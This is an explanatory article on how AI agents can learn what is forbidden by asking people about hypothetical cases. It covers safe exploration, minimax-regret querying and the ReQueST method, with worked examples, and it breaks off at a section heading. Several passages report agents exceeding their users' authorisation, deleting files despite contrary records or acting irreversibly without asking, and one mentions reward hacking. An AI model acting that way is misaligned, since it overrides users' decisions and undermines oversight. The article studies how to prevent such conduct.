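# Learning what is forbidden by asking people about hypothetical cases

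## Why a system might ask where a boundary lies instead of testing it

An AI system that acts in the world must stay within limits, and its designers can seldom write them all down beforehand. The system can discover a missing limit by crossing it and facing the consequences. It can also use a *hypothetical query*, in which it describes a case that has not happened, asks a person whether it would be acceptable, and takes the answer into account before acting. This method draws on two older fields: preference elicitation, in which analysts find out what people want by asking them about imagined choices, and safe exploration, the study of how a machine can learn about its surroundings without doing serious harm.

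### Agents, rewards and prohibitions

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions to reach a goal, such as a robot that carries medicines along hospital corridors. Its *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, such as the robot's position and speed and the people nearby. An *action* is a move the agent can make in that state, such as braking or turning. A *reward* is a number that scores each step, perhaps one point per delivery. A *Markov decision process* is a mathematical model consisting of the states, the actions, the rewards, and the probability of each next state given only the present state and the chosen action. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state. *Reinforcement learning* improves a policy by trial and error, favouring actions that have led to reward.

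A *prohibition* is a limit on what the agent may do or bring about, regardless of what it would gain by crossing that limit. The *boundary* is the line between permitted and prohibited cases. A penalty is weaker than a prohibition because enough reward can outweigh it. If the robot loses ten points for knocking over a patient and earns one for each delivery, a shortcut that knocks over one patient but allows eleven extra deliveries gains it one point overall.

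### Learning a limit by breaking it

An agent that starts without knowing the boundary and learns only from its own experience discovers what is forbidden by doing it. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that has to drive a car off a cliff to learn not to. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) mentions a mobile robot in a ditch and an embarrassing email to one's boss. It adds that existing methods for training agents on human feedback had the same defect, because people rated only what the agent had already done.

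Exploration can be dangerous. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes it as taking actions that don't seem ideal given current information but help the agent learn about its environment. Common methods choose actions at random or assume that untried actions will turn out well. In a video game, the agent may lose some points this way, but a robot helicopter may hit the ground. Designers can hard-code a few precautions, such as an override that makes the helicopter climb whenever it flies too low, but this works only when there are few possible failures and the designers know all of them.

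Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, traced the usual theoretical guarantees for exploration to the assumption that an agent can eventually reach any state from any other. This would make every mistake reparable, but it rarely holds outside toy problems; a crashed helicopter, for example, cannot take off again. They proposed restricting the agent to policies that it could break off and still return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability. Deciding whether such a policy exists is computationally intractable in general, so they used a stricter condition that a computer can check. In one of their small counterexamples, the same action in the same state can begin either a safe policy or an unsafe one, depending on what the agent does afterwards. A person asked whether that action crosses a boundary therefore cannot answer correctly without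 knowing what the agent will do next.

More recent work still makes safety a strict requirement. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) requires every policy that the agent runs while learning to be safe, as well as the final one. The agent must therefore act well before it reaches an unsafe state, because a car racing towards a cliff has violated nothing until it is too late to brake. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that the agent typically has one policy it knows to be safe and others that would perform better but might not be safe. Staying with the safe policy may mean performing much worse.

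*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) uses the "Heaven or Hell" problem to show why it is hard for an agent to learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them. The agent has two actions, one with unlimited good results and one with unlimited bad results, and no way to tell them apart. Abstaining doesn't help, because in the paper's model an agent that abstains doesn't see the reward it would have received. Some further assumption is needed, and those the paper lists include full knowledge of the limits, a fallback action known to be safe, and a *mentor*, a person the agent can ask for help. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives an everyday example of the choice, in which someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. Asking a person who already knows where the boundary lies is like buying the book, because the agent can learn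 about the danger without being exposed to it.

### What an act causes and whether it is acceptable

An agent near an unfamiliar boundary may not know what an act would cause, such as whether a hospital robot can stop in time if a door opens in front of it. It may also not know whether a given result is acceptable, such as whether the robot may pass within a hand's breadth of a patient. The agent can learn what an act causes by observing the outcome. But acceptability depends on people's judgment, so a trial teaches the agent what is acceptable only when somebody reacts to the outcome.

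People can say directly whether an outcome is acceptable, but they can say what an action will lead to only if they know. A nurse can tell a robot how close is too close without knowing its braking distance. If the robot asks whether it may take a corner at 80 cm/s, the nurse has to predict the outcome as well as judge it, and a yes may rest on a wrong guess about the brakes. If the robot instead describes the outcome, such as passing a patient at a distance of 20 cm, the nurse only has to judge whether that is acceptable.

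Some systems learn the consequences of actions separately from what people find acceptable. A *world model* predicts what will follow from the agent's actions, and a *reward model* predicts how a person would rate a state or a stretch of behaviour. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) used this division to let the agent ask about unsafe states without visiting them. The system generates hypothetical behaviour with its world model, and a user rates it. The world model itself still has to be learned from real experience. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the random exploration they used to train it may run into unsafe states, and they suggest reusing the model for many later tasks or training it on safe demonstrations instead. Rahtz and colleagues tried the method with human contractors in a simulated 3D world. The agent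 did not need to try forbidden acts, but training the world model took 160 person-hours of careful exploration by people, compared with 10 person-hours of ratings for the reward model, and the explorers still committed a small number of safety violations.

Theorists have made the same separation. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent sees its reward only when it chooses to look, and each look subtracts a fixed amount from the total it is trying to maximize. It can use what it knows about consequences to decide which rewards are worth observing. In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023), the agent explores first and then puts all its questions to a human teacher. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound on the number of questions grows with the number of steps in the task and with the square of a measure of how complicated the rewards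 can be. It does not depend on the complexity of the environment. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which agents learned complex tasks from hundreds or thousands of questions, compared with about a million steps in the environment.

Software agents built on language models can often look up a fact instead of asking about it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent should look when a read-only check can settle a claim and ask the user when no such check can. In one test case, a user asks for a folder to be deleted and says it is empty, but its record shows one item. Agents were more careful when the user made the false claim than when the user said nothing. The 27 agents that reliably did as told when the claim was true went ahead despite the record 28% of the time on average with the false claim and 67% without it, and they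 checked the contents more often with it. The record is a better source than the user for a fact of this kind, but it can't show whether the user minds losing the item, so the agent has to ask.

### Hypothetical, counterfactual and live questions

A *query* is one question put to a person, together with the form of answer it calls for. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) has an example that helps distinguish three easily confused kinds of query. A user asks an agent to tidy away program-generated files in a downloads folder. An agent that puts one such file, a thumbnail image, in the Trash has read the instruction reasonably, since the user can restore the file for 30 days. Permanently deleting the thumbnail under the same instruction goes much further.

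Before it touches any file, the agent could ask whether permanent deletion would be acceptable if it came across such a thumbnail. This is a hypothetical query. The case need never happen, so the agent can ask about acts far too dangerous to try. A *counterfactual query* changes something about a past case. For example, after moving the thumbnail to the Trash, the agent asks whether deleting it permanently would also have been acceptable. The person already knows the surrounding details and has one change to consider, but the agent can only vary cases it has encountered. (Asking how good a past event actually was is different again, because the event has already had its effects.) A *request for permission* comes in the live situation, when the agent is about to delete a particular file and waits for approval.

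Pochampally separates requests for permission from requests for a missing fact, and notes that an agent can need permission even when it knows every fact. A person who says yes in the live situation authorises the act, whereas a yes to a hypothetical query is evidence about where the boundary lies, and the person may still expect the agent to check before it deletes anything real.

Live requests have practical limits, most of which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set out early. The agent may take too many exploratory actions for a person to review, or take them too fast for a person to judge. It also has to recognise which actions are risky and have something safe to do while it waits. Volume is already a problem for coding agents. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see but reject 39% of the agent's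 plans. The two rates are not directly comparable, because most prompts probably concern routine commands, but users do at least read the plans properly, and a plan describes work that has not yet begun.

Agents also fail to stop when they should. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified reports of agents going wrong. In 4.2% of them, the agent did something consequential or hard to reverse without asking permission, while in 1.2% it asked needlessly. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding what their users had authorised. Pochampally reports that on tasks built from 44 such cases, agents overstepped in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so less often when they had asked the user first. In Pochampally's own tests, all ten models stopped to ask less often when they carried out a task than when they judged a description of it; for one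 model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Asking during a task protects the user only if the agent notices that it should ask. Asking in advance reduces this problem, though the agent still has to recognise the case when it arises.

### A worked example: the speed limit

Suppose the hospital robot's highest acceptable speed is a whole number of centimetres per second between 1 and 100, with all values equally likely. The robot does not know the number. Each trial reveals at once whether the speed tried was acceptable.

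Suppose a robot has to find its speed limit, a whole number from 1 to 100 cm/s. It can try 2 cm/s, then 3, then 4, until it goes too fast. This takes about 50 trials on average and ends in one violation, unless the limit is 100. It can also halve the range with each trial. It first tries 51 cm/s; if that is acceptable, the limit is between 51 and 100, and if not, between 1 and 50. Seven trials are always enough, because 2⁷ = 128 exceeds 100. With a limit of 37, the robot would try 51, 26, 38, 32, 35, 36 and 37, and break the limit twice, at 51 and 38. Averaged over all possible limits, about half of the trials are violations. The robot can instead ask a person about the same seven speeds, without breaking the limit.

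| Method | Average number of trials or questions | Average number of violations | Largest possible excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the speed step by step | about 50 trials | about 1 | 1 cm/s |
| Halve the range by trial | about 7 trials | between 3 and 4 | 50 cm/s |
| Halve the range by asking | about 7 questions | 0 | none |

Learning by trial and error can therefore be slow, with one small violation, or fast, with several violations, some of them large. Even the slow method is unacceptable if a single violation could do irreversible harm, as when the robot injures someone. Cautious testing from the safe side can avoid that last violation too. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a method that, with high probability, keeps every policy it tries within the constraints. But that method relies on estimates of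 how much margin remains before a constraint is violated, and the robot here learns only whether a speed was acceptable.

The zero in the last row assumes that the person knows the limit, can picture each case and answers correctly, and any of these assumptions can fail. Few people could tell from the number alone how fast 51 cm/s looks in a corridor (it is roughly a third of walking pace). Halving also cannot recover from a wrong answer. If the limit is 37 cm/s and the person wrongly allows 51, the robot never asks about a lower speed again. Even if every later answer is correct, it settles on 51 and breaks the limit whenever it runs at full speed.

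### Preference elicitation meets safe exploration

Decision analysts were asking people about imagined cases long before anyone trained a robot this way. They wanted to measure a person's *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected number. The theory goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. *Utility Assessment Methods* (Farquhar, 1982) examines about two dozen ways to measure utility, half of them new at the time. In nearly all of them, people compare gambles that nobody has to play.

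The classic question is the standard gamble, which *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization* (2012) applies to the design of software toolbars. The analyst offers a choice between a middling outcome for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst with probability 1 − *p*. The person names the *p* at which the two seem equally good. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, the lottery is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, so the middling outcome also has utility *p*. In what the paper calls conceptual elicitation, people answer such questions by imagining using each of two systems.

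Naming an exact probability is hard, and *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) includes an easier question, in which the analyst fixes *p* and the person answers only yes or no. Like the answer to the robot's question about 51 cm/s, this answer rules out part of the range but does not give the exact utility. The same paper argues that complete information about someone's preferences takes a lot of effort to collect and is usually unnecessary for a good decision.

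Unlike a prohibition, a utility function weighs every outcome against every other, but the same kinds of questions can be used to learn about both. Decision analysts asked about imagined gambles because it was convenient. Reinforcement learning added a more pressing reason, since an agent cannot safely learn about cliffs by falling off them. In 2019, Reddy and colleagues brought the two fields together. They chose which imagined behaviour a person should judge by approximating the analysts' measure of how much an answer would improve a decision.

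## Find out which prohibitions are worth asking about

An agent could ask about every object it might disturb on the way to its goal, but most of the answers would not change what it does. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) shows how an agent can identify the useful questions before asking any. The agent plans what it would do under different sets of permissions and drops every question whose answer could not affect the plan.

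### Free, locked and unknown features

In their main example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The shortest route crosses a clean carpet and would dirty it. The other routes lead through an open door, d1, and then through a closed door, d2. Two boxes, b1 and b2, stand in the way, and the robot can move either one or take a longer path around them. There is also a third box, b3, and a closed exterior door, d3. The robot knows exactly what each action would do, but not whether the user minds a dirty carpet, an open door or a box out of place.

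Zhang and colleagues describe each state by its *features*, which are separate facts such as the robot's position or whether the carpet is clean. The robot knows it may change *free* features and must not change *locked* ones. All other features are *unknown*. For the user, every feature is either free or locked, and each locked feature amounts to a prohibition. The robot treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise.

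The best policy under this rule is the solution to a *linear program*, an optimization problem in which the objective and the limits are all weighted sums of the variables. Each variable *x*(*s*, *a*) is the expected number of times the robot takes action *a* in state *s*, with later steps discounted by a factor γ. The reward for that action is *r*(*s*, *a*), and *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that it leads to state *s*′. The program maximizes the total reward, Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) *r*(*s*, *a*), with no *x* below zero and two further limits:

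- For every state *s*′, Σ *x*(*s*′, *a*′) = γ Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) + *δ*(*s*′, *s*₀). The left-hand sum covers all actions in *s*′, the right-hand sum covers all states and actions, and *δ* is 1 if *s*′ is the starting state *s*₀ and 0 otherwise.
- *x*(*s*, *a*) = 0 for every action in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value.

The first limit keeps the visit counts consistent by letting the robot act in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. The second enforces the prohibitions. If the user says the carpet is free, the robot removes the limit on states with a dirty carpet and solves the program again. The prohibitions also cover temporary changes, so if d2 is locked, the robot may not open it even if it closes it a moment later.

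### Why the robot never asks about box b3

A *dominating policy* is the best safe policy for at least one possible combination of locked and free features. A *relevant* feature is an unknown feature that at least one dominating policy changes. To find them, the robot first pretends that nothing unknown is locked and solves the program. It notes which unknown features the solution changes, locks some of those, and solves again. It continues until no new features turn up. In the example this takes five calculations:

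| Features assumed locked | Best policy | Unknown features it changes |
|---|---|---|
| none | cross the carpet | carpet |
| carpet | move b1 and open d2 | b1, d2 |
| carpet, b1 | move b2 and open d2 | b2, d2 |
| carpet, d2 | none reaches the switch | – |
| carpet, b1, b2 | walk around the boxes and open d2 | d2 |

Box b3 and door d3 never appear in the last column. Whatever the user says about the other objects, the best route neither moves b3 nor opens d3, so the robot has no reason to ask about them. It also doesn't need to ask about d1, which is already open. Boxes b1 and b2 matter only if the robot may open d2, so it makes sense to ask about d2 first. These conclusions hold only for the present task, and d3 could become relevant if the robot later had to fetch something from outside.

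With three boxes, three doors and a carpet, there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations of locked and free features, but the robot can skip nearly all of them. For example, it doesn't have to solve the case where only b1 is locked, because the best policy with nothing locked doesn't touch b1.

The same reasoning proves that the search misses nothing. For any set of locked features, if the search found only some of them relevant, it has already solved the case where just those are locked. That solution doesn't change the other features in the set, since otherwise the search would have counted them as relevant, so it is also the best policy when the whole set is locked. In the worst case, the number of calculations doubles with each relevant feature, but irrelevant features don't increase it.

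### A question chosen against an imagined adversary

There may still be more relevant features than the user has patience for. In the 2018 paper, the robot already has one safe policy and may interrupt the user once to look for a better one. It can ask about at most *k* features, and the user says whether each is free. The robot chooses its query by *minimax regret*. A query's maximum regret is the most by which another query of the same size could lead to a better policy, in the worst case over which features are really free. The robot asks the query with the smallest maximum regret.

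Let *u*(*q*, *c*) be the value of the best policy available after query *q* if the features in *c* are really free. Such a policy may change an unknown feature only if that feature is in both *q* and *c*. The robot chooses the *q* that minimizes the maximum, over all *q*′ and *c*, of *u*(*q*′, *c*) − *u*(*q*, *c*).

Take an example with numbers from the slides in which Zhang and colleagues presented the method. The robot doesn't know which of three carpets it may cross, and it can ask about two. Crossing carpets 1 and 2 costs nothing, crossing carpet 1 but going around carpet 2 costs 1, taking a separate route over carpet 3 costs 10, and avoiding all three costs 20.

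| Carpets in the query | Adversary's choice | Cost after this query | Cost after the best rival query | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | only 3 is free | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 are free | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 are free | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The robot does better to ask about carpets 1 and 3 than about carpets 1 and 2, even though 1 and 2 lie on the shortest route. If it asks about 1 and 2 and the user says no to carpet 1, permission to cross carpet 2 is useless and the robot has to take the longest way round. Asking about 1 and 3 gives it two separate chances of a shortcut and risks adding only 1 to the length of its route.

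The adversary need only pick one of the dominating policies that change at most *k* unknown features, and declare free only the features that policy changes. The robot can therefore reuse the list of policies it already has. It starts from any query, adds the features that the adversary's policy would change, and tries the new combinations until the adversary's replies add no new features.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in 1,500 simulated trials on a 6 × 6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets. Walking on carpet carried no penalty and other cells carried random penalties, so the robot usually had reason to prefer carpet. The left column and top row were always bare, which guaranteed a safe route. The algorithm found a minimax-regret query every time. Exhaustive search did too, but it soon became slow as the query grew. A greedy method that builds up a query from the adversary's preferred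 routes was faster still and often just as good for short queries. It did worse when there were many relevant features to choose from, and the gap was widest with ten relevant carpets and a query about four of them.

Minimax regret needs no estimate of how likely each feature is to be free, which is convenient when the robot has never met the user, but the robot may use its one query to guard against something very unlikely. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured expected regret with a simulated user who gave permission with a fixed probability. The minimax query did better at intermediate probabilities. When permission was very unlikely, the choice of query hardly mattered, and when it was nearly certain, the greedy method did as well as the minimax query.

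### The same criterion for unknown rewards

The regret criterion came from work on preferences. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied it to an agent that knows how the world works but has only upper and lower bounds on the reward for each action in each state. Their adversary chooses rewards within those bounds so that the agent's policy falls as far short as possible of the best alternative. The agent asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is this reward at least *b*?", with *b* halfway between the two bounds, as in the speed-limit example.

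For both its own current policy and the adversary's, the agent multiplies the width of each reward's range by the number of times it expects the policy to take the action in that state. It then asks about the reward with the largest product. A reward that neither policy ever collects has a product of zero, however little the agent knows about it.

On 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, this method brought the maximum regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. It found near-optimal policies after fewer than 50 questions but needed the rest to prove they were good. By the end, the ranges still added up to 67.8% of their original width. A simpler rule that always halved the widest range cut the total to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly, because many of its questions concerned rewards that didn't affect the decision.

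Regan and Boutilier also tested a problem in which a system shares computing resources between two servers. The agent asked about an average of only 106.5 of the 900 combinations of state and action, and regret was almost zero after 200 questions. Both tests used simulated answers that were always correct. Because this agent can trade rewards against each other, it loses at most some reward when a range is still wide. Zhang and colleagues' agent cannot make such trades with prohibitions, so it gives up any route that it has not confirmed is allowed.

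### When the robot has no safe plan

*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case where every route to the goal changes some feature that the robot doesn't know whether it may change. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists, in which case it tells the user that it can't do the job safely. It has an estimate of how likely each feature is to be free to change, and it tries to ask as few questions as possible on average. The linear program must also require a minimum expected number of visits to the goal, because otherwise standing still would count as a solution.

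Suppose there are two routes. One changes features 1 and 2, and the other changes features 1 and 3. Feature 1 is free with probability 0.5, and features 2 and 3 are each free with probability 0.6. One plausible strategy is to pursue the route most likely to be safe and ask first about the feature on it that is most likely to be free. Both routes have a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 chance of being safe, so the robot would start with feature 2 or, equally well, feature 3. It does better to start with feature 1:

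| First question | What happens | Probability | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 is locked, so neither route is safe | 0.5 | 1 |
| | 1 and 2 are free, so the first route is safe | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 2 |
| | 1 is free and 2 is locked, so 3 decides | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 3 |
| Feature 2 | 2 is free, so 1 decides | 0.6 | 2 |
| | 2 is locked and 3 is free, so 1 decides | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 3 |
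| | 2 and 3 are locked, so neither route is safe | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 2 |

Starting with feature 1 takes 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7 questions on average. Starting with feature 2 takes 0.6 × 2 + 0.24 × 3 + 0.16 × 2 = 2.24. Feature 1 is the least likely to be free, but both routes depend on it, so a "no" about feature 1 rules out both and no more questions are needed.

Zhang and colleagues generalize this by treating the search as two *set-cover* problems, where the aim is to pick at least one member of every set in a collection. In the first, each set contains the features that one route changes, here {1, 2} and {1, 3}. If every set contains a locked feature, no route is safe. In the second, the sets are the smallest groups of features that would block every route if they were all locked, here {1} and {2, 3}. If every set contains a free feature, at least one route is safe. Each answer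 helps the robot with one of the two problems, but the robot doesn't know beforehand which one it can finish.

Their simpler rule scores each feature by its expected progress on both. The score is the probability that the feature is free times the share of blocking groups that contain it, plus the probability that it is locked times the share of routes that contain it. Feature 1 scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75. Features 2 and 3 each score 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the robot correctly starts with feature 1.

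This rule can go wrong when one outcome is much more likely than the other. If feature 1 is free with probability 0.9 and the other two with probability 0.1 each, feature 1 still scores higher, by 0.55 to 0.5. But there is probably no safe route, and the quickest way to prove it is to ask about features 2 and 3. Starting with feature 1 takes 2.71 questions on average, compared with 2.09 for feature 2. A more elaborate rule avoids this mistake. It also accounts for the probability that a safe policy exists, estimates how many questions would remain after each possible answer, and chooses the feature with the fewest expected remaining questions.

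Both rules needed almost as few questions as the exact optimum in simulations on a 6 × 6 grid with five walls and 10, 12 or 14 carpets, with 200 trials for each setting. The more elaborate rule came slightly closer to the optimum. Each relevant feature can be free, locked or still unknown, so finding the exact optimum for 14 relevant carpets means considering 3¹⁴, or about 4.8 million, combinations. This took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets, while both rules were much faster. Simpler rules did well only in particular conditions, such as when most carpets were likely to be free.

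Zhang and colleagues also tried a 10 × 10 grid with 40 carpets. The robot spent five seconds listing routes and blocking groups, then chose its question from these lists, which might be incomplete. The elaborate rule again came closest to the minimum number of questions. An incomplete list doesn't make the robot unsafe, because it affects only which questions the robot asks, and the linear program still checks the final policy against every locked and unknown feature.

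### What the method takes for granted

The safety guarantee holds only if the robot has a complete and correct model of the world, the list contains every feature that matters, and the user understands each feature and answers correctly. Zhang and colleagues also assume that an answer about one feature gives no information about another, but this mainly affects how many questions the robot needs to ask.

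Independence is the easiest assumption to relax. If features 2 and 3 in the example were always either both free or both locked, one answer would settle both, and the average would fall from 1.7 questions to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. The 2018 paper suggests asking about only one box when all boxes have the same status. It also considers doors that the robot may open if it closes them before finishing. In that version, the greedy method asked whether door d2 was locked and whether the robot had to close it again. The minimax method asked whether d2 was locked and whether the carpet was. Closing a door takes only one extra step, so knowing about the carpet is more useful. But such conditions make planning harder, because in the worst case the number of combinations to check depends on the number of possible states.

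The need for a user who can answer is harder to remove. Since the early 2000s, researchers in the neighbouring field of *constraint acquisition* have put questions to an imagined user who knows a problem well but cannot state its constraints directly. According to *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data* (2026), this research has focused on the number and form of the questions. Work on noisy data is more recent and still lacks a clearly defined realistic use, and the paper cites only one study of questions that the user cannot answer. For Zhang's robot, a mistaken yes is the more serious problem, because it permanently moves a locked feature to the free list.

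The robot's model may also leave out side effects. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, describe an agent that pushes a box across a rug, but whose model doesn't include the dirt this leaves on the rug. Zhang's method would never produce a question about the rug. Their agent instead learns from human judgments of particular actions, or from exploration, to predict a penalty for similar situations. In one version, people approve or reject randomly chosen actions, and 500 such answers substantially reduced side effects on 15 × 15 grids. They restrict the method to effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, since the agent may cause some of them before it learns to avoid them.

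Saisubramanian and colleagues also object that Zhang's robot stops when it can't avoid a side effect. A user might prefer some dirt on the rug to a job that takes ten times as long. The objection is reasonable if the user merely prefers a clean rug, but the robot should stop if the rule is a real prohibition.

In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) study where questions are most useful to an agent that knows nothing about its side effects. The agent groups similar states, asks a few questions in each group, and then asks more in the groups where the answers differed most from its predictions. In four simulated settings, it caused about as little harm as the best competing methods, or less. But it starts by assuming that every action is harmless, so it may do damage if it runs out of questions. Zhang's robot starts by assuming that every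 unknown change is forbidden, so if it runs out of questions, it may only fail to finish its task. Anand and Saisubramanian also assume that people's answers are accurate.

Two papers from 2026 deal with the sorting of features, which Zhang and colleagues take as given. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that watches people carry a coffee cup across a table. If they always hold the cup upright but pass a laptop at varying distances, either they don't care about the laptop or they were too busy with the cup to show that they do. The robot can't tell which, so it says it is unsure about the laptop and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, a normalized measure of how well the robot had learned its task rose by 0.021 with these new demonstrations and fell by 0.018 with unguided ones. The effect is small, and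 the robot always named the right feature in the study.

In their later paper, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) let the robot ask people to choose between two movements instead. The robot relies on what it has learned about well-demonstrated features, gives little weight to irrelevant ones, and asks about the rest. In simulation, the result after five questions was on average 13.0% better than with a standard method, and 30.8% better in the most favourable case. When the robot wrongly classed a well-demonstrated feature as uncertain, it discarded what it had already learned and did worse until the answers made up for the loss.

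Both papers use a language model to judge which features are irrelevant to the task. This is riskier than Zhang's test for irrelevance, which proves that no useful policy would change the feature. The language model only estimates what people care about, and if it wrongly dismisses a feature, the robot may never ask about something that is forbidden.

All of these methods still need a starting list of features. Zhang's robot is cautious about features it has listed as unknown, but not about anything missing from the list. The 2018 paper mentions a cat that can escape if a housekeeping robot leaves a door open. Suppose the list includes the door but not the cat, and the user says that the robot may open the door. The linear program then has no constraint to protect the cat, so the robot will leave the door open whenever that saves time.

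## Construct hypothetical behaviour for a person to judge

Reddy and colleagues' system, reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization (ReQueST), generates clips of hypothetical behaviour for a person to judge. A person who watches a clip of Zhang's robot leaving a door open might think of the cat, even though the cat isn't on the robot's list. Nobody has to list the dangers beforehand, but the system can only show dangers that its world model can depict.

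### How ReQueST builds a question

ReQueST first needs a world model. In a car-racing game, one of three test tasks, the car drove at random while the system recorded what happened. A neural network then learned to predict the next state from the current state and action. Such a model also gives the probability of a whole *trajectory* τ, a sequence of states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, … and actions *a*₀, *a*₁, …:

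*p*(τ) ∝ *p*(*s*₀) × *p*(*s*₁ | *s*₀, *a*₀) × *p*(*s*₂ | *s*₁, *a*₁) × …

Each game state is an image. Another network compresses the image into 32 numbers and can turn 32 numbers back into an image. The system can therefore search through these numbers instead of pixels, and the results look more realistic.

To build a question, the system looks for the trajectory with the highest value of

*J*(τ) + λ log *p*(τ).

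Here *J* measures how useful the person's labels would be, log *p*(τ) measures how realistic the trajectory is, and λ, which is zero or more, sets how much realism counts. Suppose the hospital robot could choose among three clips, with made-up values for *J* and log *p*:

| Clip | *J* | log *p* | Score if λ = 0 | Score if λ = 0.001 | Score if λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot drives down an empty corridor | 0.1 | −10 | 0.1 | 0.09 | −0.9 |
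| The robot passes a patient at 20 cm | 0.8 | −40 | 0.8 | 0.76 | −3.2 |
| The robot jumps through a wall onto a bed | 1.0 | −400 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −39 |

The robot asks about jumping through a wall if the score gives no weight to realism, and about an empty corridor, where the answer is obvious, if it gives realism too much. The real system starts with some trajectory and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the score, rather than choosing from a list.

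The person labels every step of the trajectory good, unsafe or neutral, and four networks learn to predict the labels. They all train on the same data but from different random starting points, so they tend to disagree about cases unlike any the person has labelled. The reward model averages their probabilities and gives each step a reward of

*R*(good) × *p*(good) + *R*(unsafe) × *p*(unsafe) + *R*(neutral) × *p*(neutral).

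Reddy and colleagues set the three constants by hand, which affects how cautious the agent is. In a navigation task they used 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral. A step with a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe then has an expected reward of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, which is worse than a neutral step. In the racing game they used 10, −1 and 0, to keep the car from driving too timidly. There, a step with a 10% chance of being good and a 90% chance of being unsafe has an expected reward of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which is better than a neutral step. The label "unsafe" therefore becomes a penalty, which the agent may accept if the possible reward is large enough.

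After each round of labels, the system retrains the reward model and generates new trajectories, until the person is satisfied. Reddy and colleagues suggest stopping when the reward model appears to rate good and unsafe behaviour correctly, and when the cases on which the four networks disagree are also hard for a person to judge. The agent then starts work, and at every step it uses the world model to search for the action sequence with the highest predicted reward, takes the first action and plans again.

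### Four kinds of imagined behaviour

Each round produces four trajectories, one for each version of *J*. In the racing game, they looked like this:

| What *J* favours | What the car did in the clip | What the labels can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among the networks | drove to the edge of the road and slowed down | uncertainty about where the boundary lies |
| High predicted reward | followed the road round a bend | bad behaviour that the model considers good |
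| Low predicted reward | left the road as quickly as possible | a shortage of unsafe examples |
| Novelty | stood still | gaps in what the person has seen |

The system measures disagreement by how far each network's probabilities lie from the average of all four. If every network gives a step a 50% chance of being unsafe, disagreement is zero. If two networks give it a chance near 0% and two give it a chance near 100%, disagreement is high. Disagreement is a rough stand-in for information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty from the person's answer.

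Clips with high predicted reward help to catch *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns reward by exploiting a mistake in the reward model. Clips with low predicted reward give the networks enough examples of unsafe states to learn from, since these states are rare in ordinary experience. Reddy and colleagues don't claim that these clips are the most informative. Novelty helps most at the beginning, before disagreement has become a reliable guide.

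The researchers removed one kind of clip at a time to see which mattered. In the racing game, removing the low-reward clips hurt performance most. In the navigation task, only removing the disagreement clips made a difference. In a third task, recognising handwritten digits, novelty helped at first but later wasted questions, because the system kept drawing much the same digits.

All these experiments used simulated users, programs that knew the correct labels. ReQueST needed fewer labels than a method that picked trajectories at random from the same world model. In the racing game, it also did better than methods that asked only about real driving. Its score peaked near 1,700, while theirs stayed below 1,000, according to a chart published by Leike and Reddy. The real driving was repetitive and the car seldom left the road, so the reward model learned little from it about unsafe states.

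### A trap the agent had never visited

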